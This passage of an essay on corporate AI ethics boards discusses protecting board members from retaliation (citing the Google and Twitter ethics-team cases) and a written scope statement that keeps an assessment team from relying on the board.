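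Board members who could lose their jobs over an objection may keep it to themselves. Two well-known cases involve employees on an ethics team rather than a board. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Whatever the merits of each case, colleagues could easily conclude that criticism would put their jobs at risk.

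Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed over the substance of a decision. These rules would not protect a member's salary, so the company could also require the directors to approve any dismissal or demotion of a member during their term and for a year afterwards. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once their clients could no longer choose them, and a member whose manager cannot dismiss or demote them alone is in a somewhat similar position.

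Such a rule would not have helped at Twitter. In 2021, its machine learning ethics team publicly reported that the company's image-cropping software slightly favoured white people over Black people. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, mass layoffs removed almost the whole team. Musk had also become the sole director, so no independent director was left to object. Protections inside a company can end when the people who granted them leave, which is one reason to give important findings to someone outside as well.

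The remaining condition concerns the assessment team. Schuett and colleagues think that clear expectations and good incentives can limit the team's reliance on the ethics board. The simplest measure is a written statement of what the ethics board did not check, sent to the team and the product managers at the start, while they can still fill the gaps:

> We will look for missing hazards, comment on four ratings and read a sample of test records. We will not repeat your tests, review the code, check the other 13 ratings, or test whether the safety filter can withstand attacks by experts. If you don't do these things, you can assume that nobody will. We ask you to sign your register as complete before you send it to us. We will also examine two ratings chosen at random, without telling you in advance which ones.

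The random choice makes it harder to relax about any particular hazard. The signed register gives the company a record of what the team found by itself, which it can compare across products. If the ethics board finds five missing hazards this year and nine next year, the board may have improved, or the team may have started to leave the work to it. The company can find out which by having an outsider review both years' signed registers without seeing the board's additions.
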